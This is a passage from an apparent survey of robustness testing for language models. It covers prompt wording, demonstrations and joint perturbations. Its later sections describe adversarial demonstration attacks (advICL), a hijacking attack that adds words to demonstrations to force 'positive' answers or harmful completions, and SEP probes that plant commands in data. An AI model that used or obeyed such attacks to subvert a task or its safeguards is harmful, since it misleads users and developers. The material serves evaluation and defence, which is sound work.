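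On the mathematics questions, a program that recognised equivalent expressions gave results about as stable as the judge's, so a judge is not always necessary. Judging also cut the standard deviation for an older model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, from 0.141 to 0.018.

This is strong evidence against treating a change in benchmark accuracy as a change in what the model knows. It is weaker evidence that wording has no effect on individual answers, which the paper's own human check gives reason to doubt. Three students marked answers to 50 questions from each set under all 12 templates. Only 73% of the questions were answered correctly under every template or incorrectly under every template, with 86% on ARC-Challenge and 52% on GPQA Diamond. Hua and colleagues interpret these figures as a sign of stability, but for the other 27% of questions, at least one template changed whether the answer was correct.

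Average accuracy can hide such changes because they cancel out. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly under each of two templates, but gets no question wrong under both. Its accuracy is the same, but 20 answers have changed between right and wrong, and these are the changes a robustness tester is looking for. Some of the 27% may have other causes, since the mathematics templates also came with different demonstrations and the students sometimes disagreed, most often about answers to questions on stories.

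An answer in the wrong form can also be a fault in a finished product. A program that sorts reviews by looking for the word "negative" will fail on "This review is unfavourable", even though a reader would accept that answer. Testers should therefore keep the full text of each answer and record wrong answers separately from correct answers in an unexpected form.

The wording of the judge's own instruction can also affect its verdict. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), rewording this instruction changed the judge's verdicts and in some settings reversed the ranking of the models. Combining the verdicts from several wordings made the results more stable. In a much smaller test in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), with two wordings, ten questions and two judges, the preferred answer changed in 5 of 20 comparisons.

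These findings do not overturn the result of Hua and colleagues. Their judge had the easier task of comparing an answer with a known correct one, and it agreed closely with the students. A different judge also gave nearly the same scores on ARC-Challenge. But Hua and colleagues did not test how rewording the judge's instruction would change its verdicts.

Such a test also has to allow for random variation. *JudgeSense* (2026), a set of 880 items, each with two wordings of the judge's instruction, starts from the observation that a judge can give different verdicts on the same input.

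### Newer models

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) includes two commercial models from 2025, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, along with open models from the Llama and Qwen families. Most of its changes affect the question or the whole input, so the results do not isolate the effect of changing the instruction. The models wrote out their answers, so probability scoring cannot explain the results. However, they had to answer multiple-choice questions with a letter, so some errors may be in the format of the reply.

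The accuracy drops below are for the most harmful variant of each kind of change, averaged over six sets of multiple-choice questions. Typos, deleted words and odd spacing lowered accuracy by 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 points for GPT-5. Paraphrases lowered it by only 0.4 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and at most 1.2 for the open models, but by 5.7 for GPT-5. Stray quotation marks, spaces and line breaks around the input lowered it by 21.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B, but by no more than 1.9 for either commercial model. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it might do better in its normal settings.

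The small losses from paraphrases match what Hua and colleagues found. However, Romanou and colleagues point out that GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases and may have made the questions easier by rewording them in standard language. A single change altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases.

They also split the variation in correctness into two parts:

Var(Y) = Var over items (average of Y across wordings) + average over items (Var of Y across wordings)

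Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The first part is large if some items are consistently harder than others, and the second is large if a model gets the same item right under one wording and wrong under another. The second part made up about half of the total for most open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. These shares are upper limits on the effect of wording, because the researchers ran each input once and could not separate that effect from random variation.

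Wording can account for half of the variation in correctness even when it affects few items. If a model always gets 95% of the items right and gets each of the other 5% right under half of the wordings, its accuracy is 97.5%, yet wording accounts for 51% of the variation.

Some newer tests found no effect. In *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), four models were tested on dilemmas such as whether to shelter a dog or a watercolour from the rain first. Paraphrasing 262 questions produced no statistically reliable change in how often the models prioritised the dog or its equivalent in other dilemmas. Two other language models had screened the paraphrases beforehand. The result also concerns average rates, which could again hide changes in individual answers.

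Letting a model reason before it answers has not reliably made it robust to changes in the prompt. In the Brittlebench experiments, Claude Opus 4.5 lost an average of 2.79 points under three word-level changes without reasoning, and still lost 2.38 with it. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), GPT-4o solved 90 of 100 school mathematics problems when told to work step by step, but only 70 after letter-swap typos were added. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tested models that score a robot's behaviour against a written instruction. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5.1 became less sensitive to rewording and Claude Sonnet 4.6 became more sensitive. Larger models also tended to be more sensitive than smaller ones in the same family.

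## Changing the demonstrations

Demonstrations steer a language model without changing its weights, as training would. They are text in the input and affect only that query. If the input contains two reviews, each followed by "Sentiment:" and a label, the most likely continuation after a third review is another label of the same kind. Researchers call this in-context learning.

Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, describe it as a weighing of hypotheses:

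p(y | x, D) ≈ Σₕ p(y | x, h) q(h | D)

Here y is a possible answer to the test item x. Each h is a hypothesis about what the input calls for, such as the task and the features of the text that matter, and q(h | D) is its weight given the demonstrations D. (Qiu and colleagues write an integral instead of a sum.) Suppose one hypothesis gives "positive" a probability of 0.95 and another gives it 0.10. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the overall probability of "positive" is about 0.87. If a change to the demonstrations shifts the weights to 0.4 and 0.6, that probability falls to 0.44 and the answer flips. Qiu and colleagues offer this as a simplified picture, since nobody has shown that the network computes such a sum.

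A tester can vary which demonstrations the input contains, as well as their order, labels and wording. The table shows each change applied to two demonstrations from *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (Lu, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021). The changed versions are illustrative, and the test item is always "a warm and funny film".

| Change | First demonstration | Second demonstration |
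|---|---|---|
| None | the greatest musicians: positive | redundant concept: negative |
| Choice | a thrilling final act: positive | redundant concept: negative |
| Order | redundant concept: negative | the greatest musicians: positive |
| Labels | the greatest musicians: negative | redundant concept: positive |
| Wording | the finest musicians: positive | redundant idea: negative |

The answer should still be "positive" after a change to the selection, order or wording of the demonstrations, because every demonstration is still correct. Flipping the labels makes the expected answer unclear, because a model that follows the demonstrations should answer "negative", while one that uses the ordinary meaning of the labels should answer "positive".

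### Choice and order

Demonstrations work better when they resemble the items the software will process. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu et al., 2022) reports that replacing the texts in the demonstrations with random sentences from an unrelated collection lowered performance by 3 to 16 percentage points in most of the settings tested.

Many applications therefore retrieve the demonstrations most similar to each test item. *Contrast Matters* (2026) examines this practice in models further trained on inputs with demonstrations, covering translation, database queries and the conversion of sentences into formal representations. Models trained with similar demonstrations did worse on items that had no close match and were more likely to copy a demonstration's answer. Models trained with random demonstrations gained little from similar ones. A test set for such software should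 include items with near-duplicates in the demonstration pool and items with none.

The order of the demonstrations can affect accuracy even when the set stays the same. Lu and colleagues took four demonstrations from SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, and tried all 24 orders on OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3 models. The same model could classify over 85% of the sentences correctly with one order and do little better than guessing with another. Larger models' accuracy varied less on this task, but order still affected them when they had to separate subjective from objective sentences.

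A good order for one model was often a bad one for another. One order gave 88.7% accuracy with the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 and 51.6% with the 0.8-billion version. The rank correlation of the 24 orders between the 2.7-billion and 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 models was only 0.05. A developer who switches to a larger model of the same family therefore needs to test the order again. Adding demonstrations raised accuracy but did not reliably reduce the variation between orders. It also makes testing every order impractical, since eight demonstrations have 40,320 possible orders.

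Under most of the bad orders, the model gave one label far too often. Lu and colleagues used this to find better orders without labelled data. They had the model generate unlabelled test texts, classified these under each order, and computed

−Σᵥ pᵥ log pᵥ

where pᵥ is the share of the texts that received label v. With two labels and natural logarithms, the score is 0.69 for an even split and 0.20 when 95% of the answers are the same. Choosing orders with high scores improved results by 13% on average, relative to the starting performance. The method suits tasks whose labels are about equally common. In a fraud filter, where nearly every correct answer is "no", a high score would be a bad sign.

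*Order Matters* (2025) describes controlled experiments to separate the effect of the demonstrations' order from the effect of which demonstrations are chosen. *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt* (2025) keeps the order fixed and moves the whole block of demonstrations to different places in the input, a position that testers can also vary.

### Labels

In the best-known experiment on labels, Min and colleagues replaced the correct label of every demonstration with one drawn at random. They tested six language models on 26 datasets, with 16 demonstrations per input, and scored each model's answers in two ways. Performance usually fell by no more than 5 points, and the average drop was 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple-choice questions. Using random English words as labels lowered performance more, by 5 to 16 points under the usual scoring method. Min and colleagues concluded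 that demonstrations help mainly by showing the set of labels, the kind of text and the layout.

This seems to conflict with other experiments in which wrong labels cause large losses. Part of the explanation is that random labels are often correct. With two possible labels, about 8 of 16 random labels will be correct, so the demonstrations support neither the true rule nor its opposite. If every label is wrong, all 16 support the opposite rule.

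That can't be the whole explanation, because Min and colleagues also tried labels that were all wrong. GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, then lost nearly 10 points on classification but still did better than with no demonstrations. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) shows that averages over many datasets had hidden much larger effects. On one set of hate-speech data, GPT-J's accuracy differed by as much as 80 points between correct and entirely wrong labels. The paper fits a straight line to each dataset:

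accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × share of correct labels

The slope β₁ averaged 0.309 over 17 datasets in the paper's own setup and reached 0.815 on the hate-speech data. Mislabeling one of eight demonstrations lowers the share of correct labels by 12.5 points, so the predicted loss is about 4 points on average and 10 on the hate-speech data. The slope was small on tasks where the model was close to guessing. It was also smaller under the channel method, which scores each label by how probable it makes the test item's text. Min and colleagues used this method for part of their results.

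Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, add that accuracy can miss the effect of random labels. With random labels, the average log probability that Llama-2-70B gave to the correct SST-2 label fell by 0.51. This is equivalent to a fall in probability from 0.95 to 0.57, which would leave the answer unchanged. The effect also grew with the number of demonstrations and model size, whereas Min and colleagues mostly used 16 demonstrations and had only one model above 20 billion parameters.

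Larger models are also more likely to follow flipped labels. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) tested this with 16 demonstrations per label in each input. With every label flipped, the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it mostly followed the demonstrations. Small models hardly changed their answers. The versions of Google's PaLM models trained to follow instructions never fell clearly below chance, while the plain versions fell as low as 31%. But text-davinci-002 belongs to a family that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, so such training does not always prevent a model from adopting flipped labels. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that further training with arbitrary symbols as labels restored the ability to follow flipped labels.

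*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct classified 92.5% of the SST-2 sentences correctly with eight correct demonstrations, but only 47.4% with eight demonstrations whose labels were flipped. The flipped labels therefore affected the model, but it did not follow them consistently. One flipped demonstration lowered accuracy by only 5 to 10 points on the sentiment tasks. The paper also reports that the model never gave an answer that was both correct and consistent with the flipped labels, but no such answer is possible when there are only two labels.

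These results suggest that a tester should treat label changes as a check on data quality. Flipping one or two labels imitates the mistakes of a hurried annotator, and the correct answer stays clear because the other demonstrations still support it. Flipping every label mainly tests whether the model follows the demonstrations or the usual meaning of the words.

### Wording

Correctly labeled demonstrations can also lower accuracy. Qiu and colleagues gave models 32 demonstrations from SST-2 and changed some or all of them. In one, they changed "I can say" to "I can't say" before praise for a film and switched the label from positive to negative to match. With all 32 changed, accuracy on ordinary test items fell from 96.4% to 56.9% for Llama-2-7B and from 98.2% to 66.0% for Llama-3.1-8B. The largest Gemma-4 and Qwen-3.5 models, which are much newer, were almost unaffected.

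As a control, the researchers replaced the texts with neutral facts, such as a sentence about the sunrise. This did little harm, so the larger losses probably do not come from confusion about the task. Qiu and colleagues suggest that many demonstrations with a reversal make the model more likely to treat the test item as if it had one too.

The sentiment experiment changed both the texts and their labels. A second experiment is closer to robustness testing because it did not change the answers. Each input contained eight logic puzzles with worked solutions. The researchers added irrelevant facts to the puzzles and shuffled the premises. The table shows accuracy on the hardest puzzles.

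| Model under test | No demonstrations | Eight unchanged | Eight changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.0% | 57.8% | 51.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 58.3% | 75.0% | 69.7% |
| Qwen-3.5-27B | 82.0% | 87.1% | 86.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 87.3% | 85.9% | 84.6% |

The changes cancelled the benefit of the demonstrations for Llama-3.1-8B. For Gemma-4-31B, even the unchanged demonstrations did not help, so removing them would be a simple way to avoid the risk. Qiu and colleagues define the usefulness of a demonstration as how much the error rate rises when it is left out. A tester can measure this with one extra validation run per demonstration, and a negative value means the demonstration is harmful.

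The position of the changed demonstrations also affected accuracy, but not in the same way for every model. Kossen and colleagues found that models rely more on demonstrations close to the test item. Llama-2-7B fits this pattern. With 28 of the 32 SST-2 demonstrations changed, its accuracy was 58.1% when they were the last 28 and 70.1% when they were the first 28. Llama-3.1-8B showed the opposite pattern, with 92.8% when the last 28 were changed and 85.2% when the first 28 were.

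### Searching for harmful wordings

Qiu and colleagues randomly chose which demonstrations to change. The advICL method in *Adversarial Demonstration Attacks on Large Language Models* instead searches for harmful changes. It runs in TextAttack, with a mask that allows changes only to the texts of the demonstrations. Like TextFooler, it ranks the words by the effect of deleting each one, then changes them in that order until the answer flips or the search reaches its limit. For each word, it tries inserting, deleting or swapping letters, or replacing the whole word. It keeps the change that most lowers the correct label's score for the test item, provided the demonstration stays similar enough to the original.

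The similarity check compares each demonstration with its original. A sentence encoder turns both versions into vectors, and their cosine similarity must be at least 0.8. Checking the full input at once would be weaker, because a badly damaged demonstration has little effect on the similarity of a long text. On SST-2, human annotators found 65% to 74% of the changed texts coherent, grammatical and fluent when the full input was checked at once, and 88% to 90% when each demonstration was checked separately.

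These ratings do not show that the labels were still correct, and high similarity does not guarantee that they were. Qiu and colleagues reversed the sentiment of SST-2 sentences, yet the changed sentences had an average cosine similarity of 0.919 to the originals. Their encoder may have differed from advICL's, but a threshold of 0.8 could easily accept a sentence with reversed sentiment.

In one example, LLaMA-7B classified an article about an English footballer as "Athlete" with a probability of 89%. The demonstrations were about a river, a plant, a frog and a record. After small changes to the demonstrations, such as misspelling "River" as "Rievr", the model classified the article as "Artist" with a probability of 48%.

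The researchers tested GPT2-XL, LLaMA-7B and Vicuna-7B, a chat model based on LLaMA-7B. The success rates below are for one, four and eight demonstrations. DBpedia contains encyclopedia articles in 14 categories, TREC contains questions sorted by type, and the task in RTE is to decide whether one sentence follows from another.

| Dataset | LLaMA-7B: 1, 4, 8 | Vicuna-7B: 1, 4, 8 |
|---|---|---|
| DBpedia | 59.4%, 91.3%, 97.7% | 48.2%, 88.2%, 96.1% |
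| SST-2 | 41.9%, 44.0%, 56.4% | 28.1%, 45.3%, 67.1% |
| TREC | 42.0%, 78.4%, 90.8% | 32.7%, 79.1%, 79.4% |
| RTE | 77.6%, 99.7%, 100% | 57.9%, 91.9%, 99.1% |

The researchers conclude that more demonstrations make a model less robust, but each extra demonstration also gives the search more words to change and its own similarity allowance. A fairer comparison would limit the total number of changed words. Some of the models were also weak before any changes. With eight unchanged demonstrations, LLaMA-7B answered only 61.8% of the RTE questions correctly, while guessing between the two possible answers would get about half right.

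The SST-2 results for LLaMA-7B show how a success rate can mislead. As the number of demonstrations increased from one to eight, the model's normal accuracy rose from 69.0% to 92.2%, while its accuracy after the search stayed at about 40%. The success rate rose because there were more correct answers that the search could turn wrong. The template also affected the success rate on SST-2. With a different template, the rate was 81.0% for one demonstration and 87.1% for eight, at least 30 points higher in each case.

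### Carry-over to new test items

Like ABFS, advICL searches separately for each test item, whereas finished software often uses the same demonstrations throughout. The researchers therefore tested the changed demonstrations on items not used in the search. They also built a second version, Transferable-advICL, which looks for one set of demonstrations that lowers accuracy on many items. It runs the search on each of 15 items in random order and keeps a new version of the demonstrations only if it lowers accuracy over all 15. It goes through the items three times.

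The table shows LLaMA-7B's accuracy on unseen items with eight demonstrations.

| Dataset | Unchanged | Changed for one other item | Changed for 15 other items |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBpedia | 78.6% | 52.7% | 21.7% |
| SST-2 | 93.7% | 71.4% | 55.3% |
| TREC | 59.4% | 54.3% | 29.7% |
| RTE | 63.9% | 65.3% | 57.7% |

On RTE, for every item the model had answered correctly, advICL found a change to the demonstrations that made it fail, but those changes did not harm results on other items. Success rates for single items are therefore a poor guide to how the software would perform with one flawed set of demonstrations. On DBpedia and SST-2, even changes made for a single item considerably harmed results on other items. The researchers ran this test on only one of their three models, which was released in 2023.

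### Hijacking through demonstrations

Zhou and colleagues describe an attack that uses the model's gradients and also has to work on many items. The attacker adds a few words to each demonstration, and these do not have to fit the surrounding text. A perturbation in a robustness test should leave the demonstration natural and correct, so the added words do not qualify.

In the sentiment tests, the target answer was always "positive". The researchers tested four open models, the newest of which was Llama-3.1-8B, on two sets of film reviews, SST-2 and Rotten Tomatoes. With eight demonstrations, all four models classified fewer than 1% of the negative reviews in each set correctly. Their accuracy on positive reviews was at or near 100%, so a tester who checked only those would notice nothing wrong. The attack was less reliable with two demonstrations. Llama-3.1-8B still classified 73.4% of the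 negative SST-2 reviews correctly, down from 86.0% before the attack.

The added words also worked with other demonstrations, and words found on one set of film reviews worked on the other. Zhou and colleagues compared their attack with an adapted version of advICL, which did much less damage. With eight demonstrations on SST-2, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on negative reviews rose from 81.0% with unchanged demonstrations to 85.8% under the adapted advICL, while its accuracy on positive reviews fell from 97.4% to 83.6%. The researchers ran this version as a baseline for their own attack, so the results may understate how effective advICL can be.

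Their defence adds a few clean demonstrations to the input, before or after the altered ones. The table shows accuracy on negative SST-2 reviews in the tests with four altered demonstrations.

| Model under test | No attack | Attack | Clean ones first | Clean ones last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 93.8% | 2.0% | 56.0% | 33.8% |
| Vicuna-7B | 81.4% | 19.0% | 69.6% | 17.8% |
| LLaMA-13B | 88.0% | 13.4% | 68.4% | 13.2% |
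| Llama-3.1-8B | 91.6% | 8.2% | 41.8% | 43.8% |

Clean demonstrations at the start helped every model but restored none of them fully. At the end, just before the test item, they did not help Vicuna-7B or LLaMA-13B. When the researchers used the attack to get models to answer harmful requests, the end was the better position. For the instruction-following version of Llama-3.1-8B, clean demonstrations at the end cut the attack's success rate from 62.0% to 9.3%, but at the start they left it slightly higher, at 66.4%. A developer using this defence would need to test both positions on their own task. An attacker who expected the defence could search for words that work with clean demonstrations present, so the protection may be weaker in practice.

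## Changing several parts of the input at once

A joint perturbation may change more than one part of the full input in the same test. It turns [P; D; x] into [P′; D′; x′], and the correct answer should stay the same. AORTA and ABFS treat the instruction and the test item as one text and can replace words anywhere in it. A failing case from either method may therefore have changes in only the instruction, only the test item, or both.

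### Joint failures

In a joint failure, undoing either change restores the correct answer. For an instruction P and an item x, this means [P′; x′] gives a wrong answer while [P; x], [P′; x] and [P; x′] all give the right one. If the tester has also changed the demonstrations, undoing any one of the three changes must restore the correct answer.

The table shows the main possibilities for an item that the model classified correctly at the start.

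| Instruction changed | Item changed | Both changed | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Wrong | Joint failure |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | The instruction change is enough |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | The item change is enough |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Either change is enough |
| Right | Wrong | Right | The instruction change cancels the harm |

A tester who runs only the version with both changes cannot tell the first four rows apart.

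Testers can also compare average accuracy across many items. The figures below are invented.

| | Original items | Changed items |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | 90% | 84% |
| Changed instruction | 86% | 65% |

The changed instruction costs 4 percentage points and the changed items cost 6. If the two losses simply added up, accuracy with both changes would be 80%. It is 65%, so the interaction is −15 points:

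interaction = A(P′, x′) − A(P′, x) − A(P, x′) + A(P, x) = 65 − 86 − 84 + 90 = −15

Here A is the accuracy for each combination. The interaction is related to the number of joint failures (items that fail only when both changes are made) but does not equal it. Suppose the model originally gets 10 of 100 items wrong, and those 10 stay wrong throughout. Changing only the instruction breaks 4 other items, changing only the item text breaks 6, and changing both breaks 25. At most 10 of those 25 fail under a single change, so at least 15 are joint failures. If the 4 items are among the 6, and all 6 also fail under both changes, there are 19 joint failures. With the same overlap, there would be 4 joint failures even if accuracy with both changes were 80% and the interaction were zero.

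The size of the interaction also depends on how the tester expects losses to combine. If each change preserves a fixed share of the correct answers, the expected accuracy is 90% × (86/90) × (84/90) = 80.3%, close to the 80% obtained by adding the losses. The two methods' results differ more when the losses are larger. If each change alone cut accuracy from 90% to 50%, adding the losses would give an expected accuracy of 10%, while multiplying the shares would give about 28%. If the measured accuracy were 28%, the interaction would be +18 points by the additive method and about zero by the multiplicative method.

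Detecting a small interaction requires many items. With a separate sample of 1,000 items for each of the four combinations, the standard error of the interaction in the example is about 2.4 points. With 100 items each, it is about 7.6 points. Using the same items for all four combinations usually reduces the standard error.

### The argument for joint testing

Xiao and colleagues' case for joint testing amounts to the following argument:

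1. The model's output depends on the whole input.
2. The parts of the input interact.
3. Tests that change only one part at a time therefore miss failures.

In the AORTA paper, Xiao and colleagues write that testing the instruction and the item separately neglects the "intricate interactions" between them. In the ABFS paper, Xiao and colleagues cite *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) as evidence that models struggle to separate the two.

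Changes to the instruction, the demonstrations and the item can each alter the answer, but this does not mean that their effects interact. A reworded instruction might lower the score of the correct label by the same amount for every item, however it is worded.

Two changes can cause a joint failure, in which the answer is wrong only when both are made, even if neither change alters the effect of the other. Suppose a model chooses between two labels and gives the correct one a probability of 88%, which corresponds to log-odds of 2.0. (Log-odds are the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and they are zero when both labels are equally likely.) Changing the instruction lowers the log-odds by 1.2, and so does changing the item. Either change alone leaves them at 0.8, or 69%, and the answer stays correct. The two together bring them to −0.4, or 40%, and the model chooses the wrong label.

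The conclusion that separate tests miss failures is thus easier to defend than the claim about interactions. By definition, testing one part at a time cannot reveal a joint failure. But the same item may fail after a stronger change to one part, such as an instruction change that lowers the log-odds by 2.1. A tester who only wants to know which items are fragile may therefore find many of them without a joint search. The value of joint testing depends on how many items fail only when both parts change.

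### Instructions and data

Zverev and colleagues studied whether models treat a piece of text differently depending on where it appears. A mail program, for example, should carry out the user's request to summarise an email but ignore a request inside that email. The researchers insert a short command, which they call a probe, into either the instruction or the data, and compare the results:

separation = average of d(g(P, c + x), g(P + c, x))

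Here g gives the probability of every possible output, c is the probe, and d measures the difference between two sets of probabilities. The average covers many instructions, items and probes. A model that joins the two parts into one text would score zero because it would receive the same text both times.

Nobody can list every possible output of a language model, so the researchers use a simpler measure. Each probe has an answer containing a word that is otherwise unlikely to appear. For example, one instruction asks for the sentiment of a text about a product launch, and the probe asks what a group of crows is called. If "murder" appears in the output, the model has answered the probe. The researchers take the cases in which the word appears when the probe is in the instruction, and the score is the share of these in which the word does not appear when the probe is in the data.

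The researchers built a set of 9,160 such cases, called SEP, and tested nine models on it. They put the instruction in the system prompt and the data in the user's message. Scores ranged from 13.3% for Phi-3-mini to 73.2% for Gemma-2B, and GPT-4 scored 20.8%. They then told each model which part to follow, using the wording that worked best for it on separate data. GPT-4's score rose to 95.3%, while Gemma-7B's stayed at 56.9%. GPT-4 had generated much of the dataset, which may have given it an advantage.

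Fine-tuning raised the average score of the seven open models from 37.5% to 95.5%. However, the models then answered only 50.0% of the probes placed in the instruction, down from 67.8%, so they had become worse at following legitimate commands.

Because a probe is a new command, unlike a synonym or a typo, the results do not show how often small changes to the instruction and the item combine to cause a failure. The score also does not include the answer to the main task. In the crow example, GPT-4 and Llama-3-8B labelled the text negative and then answered the probe, so a program that searches the output for the label could still have worked. GPT-3.5 did not answer the probe but labelled the text neutral.

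The results do contain a different kind of interaction. GPT-4 answered the probe in the data in 79.2% of the counted cases without explicit rules and in 4.7% with them, so the effect of the same addition to the data depended heavily on the instruction. This supports the claim that the parts interact, but the additions were a full command and a paragraph of rules, much larger than the changes in a robustness test.

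*ASIDE* (2025) proposes changing the model itself by rotating the embeddings of the data, the vectors that represent its tokens inside the network, so that the same word is represented differently in instructions and in data. Models with this change separated instructions from data better by the measure of Zverev and colleagues, even without safety training. Joint tests on a model with and without the change would show whether poor separation contributes to joint failures. Better separation may not prevent all of them, since the model must still apply the instruction to the data, and two small losses can still add up.

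### Noise in the demonstrations and the question

Two changes can also partly cancel each other. Zheng and Saparov (2023), in *Noisy Exemplars Make Large Language Models More Robust*, changed the test question first alone and then together with the demonstrations. They tested GPT-3.5-Turbo and the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and StrategyQA, a set of questions that require multi-step reasoning.

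The table shows the four kinds of change applied to a problem in which Elsa has five cars, Anna has two more, and the task is to find the total.

| Change | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Typo | Swap neighbouring letters in a word, with a probability of 10% | "2 more cras than Elsa" |
| Synonym | Replace a noun or verb using WordNet, with a probability of 20% | "2 more vehicles than Elsa" |
| Repetition | Repeat an earlier sentence just before the question | "Elsa has 5 cars" appears twice |
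| Shortcut | Add the first step of the solution | "Anna has 7 cars" |

In the first experiment, the researchers changed only the test question and compared three ways of prompting the model to reason. Chain-of-thought prompting gives the model a demonstration with the reasoning written out, and least-to-most prompting gives it one that divides the problem into easier subproblems. The third method gives no demonstration and tells the model to think step by step.

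Synonyms reduced accuracy the most. On GSM8K, they lowered GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy by 9.7 to 12.2 percentage points, depending on the prompting method, compared with 4.6 to 6.2 for repetition and 3.4 to 4.4 for typos. Some of the losses may have occurred because the edits changed the meaning of the problems. In the changed version of the car problem, Anna has two more "vehicles" than Elsa, but the question is about the number of "automobiles", so the answer is no longer certain. Zheng and Saparov acknowledge that repetition can have a similar effect, since repeating that a man walked into a bar could mean that he did so twice.

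The second experiment used eight demonstrations and changed the questions in none, one, two, four or all of them. The test question always contained the same kind of change. Accuracy generally rose with the number of changed demonstrations. For GPT-3.5-Turbo on GSM8K, changing all eight instead of none raised accuracy by an average of 3.5 points for the three kinds of change other than typos, with gains between 1.1 and 11.4 points. With synonyms and chain-of-thought prompting, the model scored 4.8 points higher with eight changed demonstrations than with no demonstrations at all.

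Changing the demonstrations did not help with typos, perhaps because the training data already contains so many typos that a few more examples add little. Llama-2-13B also did not improve with shortcuts.

Zheng and Saparov interpret the gains as the model adapting to the noise. To measure an interaction, they would also have needed results for unchanged questions, once with eight changed demonstrations and once with eight unchanged ones. Their results don't rule out that the changed demonstrations were better in general. That is less likely given that noise in the demonstrations lowered accuracy on Qiu and colleagues' logic puzzles, but the models and tasks were different, so the comparison is only suggestive.

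Two harmful changes could partly cancel. Suppose, as an invented example, that accuracy is 80% with no changes, 77% with changed demonstrations, 70% with changed questions and 74% with both. If the separate losses of 3 and 10 points added up, accuracy would be 67%, so the interaction is +7 points. A tester who adds the same noise everywhere would measure a loss of 6 points and miss the 10-point loss that occurs when only the questions change. That case is important to test because many products combine carefully written demonstrations with untidy user messages.

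### More words to change

The main objection to the joint-testing results is that a joint search has more possible changes to try. Suppose an instruction has 80 words and an item has 20, and replacing any one word has an independent 1% chance of flipping the answer. Replacing each word of the item in turn finds a failure for 1 − 0.99²⁰ = 18% of items. Doing the same for the instruction finds one for 55%, and for all 100 words, 63%. The joint search appears far more effective than testing the item alone, but every failure it found came from changing a single word, so separate searches of the instruction and the item would together have found the same 63%.

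Testing for interaction requires comparing the items that fail in a joint search with those that fail in at least one of the two separate searches. A high success rate for joint testing is not evidence of interaction.

Neither the AORTA paper nor the ABFS paper makes this comparison. Xiao and colleagues tested the components of ABFS by changing the input with random characters, random words or synonyms from two sources, and then by removing parts of the search method. For AORTA, Xiao and colleagues removed two features of the search. In every version, the search could still change both the instruction and the item. The five older methods also searched the whole input, so the new methods' higher success rates do not measure what including the instruction adds. The AORTA paper claims that changing only the item often fails to alter the output, but it does not report a test restricted to the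 item.

The change rates that Xiao and colleagues report for ABFS suggest that joint failures were uncommon among the failing film reviews. A joint failure requires at least two replaced words, one in each part, but the rates work out to an average of 1.0 to 1.1 replaced words per failing case on four of the models and 1.4 on Llama-2-70b. Every failing case has at least one replaced word, so an average of 1.1 means at most about 10% can have two or more. The limit for Llama-2-70b is about 40%. These limits are rough because reviews vary in length, and joint failures may be rarer still because some cases with two replacements may have both in the same part.

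The averages are low partly because ABFS tries replacing single words throughout the text before it combines replacements, and it stops at the first failure. If an item has both single-word and multi-word failures, ABFS will usually find a single-word one, so the limits apply only to the failures it found.

If a failing case has exactly two replaced words, one in the instruction and one in the item, the same search order means that ABFS should already have tried each replacement alone without causing a failure. Counting such cases in the search records could therefore give a first count of joint failures.

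### A fairer comparison

To measure the benefit of joint testing, a tester could run three searches on the same model and items. One would change only the instruction, another only the item, and the third both. To keep the comparison fair, the tester could make the same number of words replaceable in each search and allow at most two replacements.

| Search | Words it may replace | Possible pairs of words | Pairs with one word in each part |
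|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 10 in the instruction | 45 | 0 |
| Item only | 10 in the item | 45 | 0 |
| Both | 5 in each | 45 | 25 |

Each word should have the same number of synonyms, and each search should have the same query limit. Even then, the instruction may contain more sensitive words than the item, or fewer. If so, a joint search that gains nothing from combining changes would probably have a success rate between those of the two single-part searches. A rate clearly above both would be evidence that combinations matter. The tester could then restore each part of the failing inputs in turn and count the failures that require both changes.

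A second comparison, using the same number of queries for each approach, would show whether joint or separate testing is more useful in practice. Suppose a tester has 500 queries for each of 1,000 items. The tester uses 250 to vary only the instruction, which finds failures for 300 items, and 250 to vary only the item, which finds failures for 250. If 100 items fail in both tests, 450 items fail in total. If a joint search with all 500 queries per item finds failures for 500 items, it is the better choice. If it finds failures for 420, separate tests are better, and they also show which part to repair.

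Random variation can create false joint failures. If a model answers every version of an item correctly 90% of the time, regardless of the changes, the chance that it fails only on the version with both changes is 0.1 × 0.9³, or 7.3%. A test of 1,000 items would report about 73 joint failures even though the changes had no effect. Running each version five times and taking the majority answer would reduce this to about 8. A search makes the problem worse because it tries hundreds of changed inputs and stops at the first wrong answer. Testers should therefore rerun all four versions after the search ends and use only the new answers.

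### Covering pairs of changes

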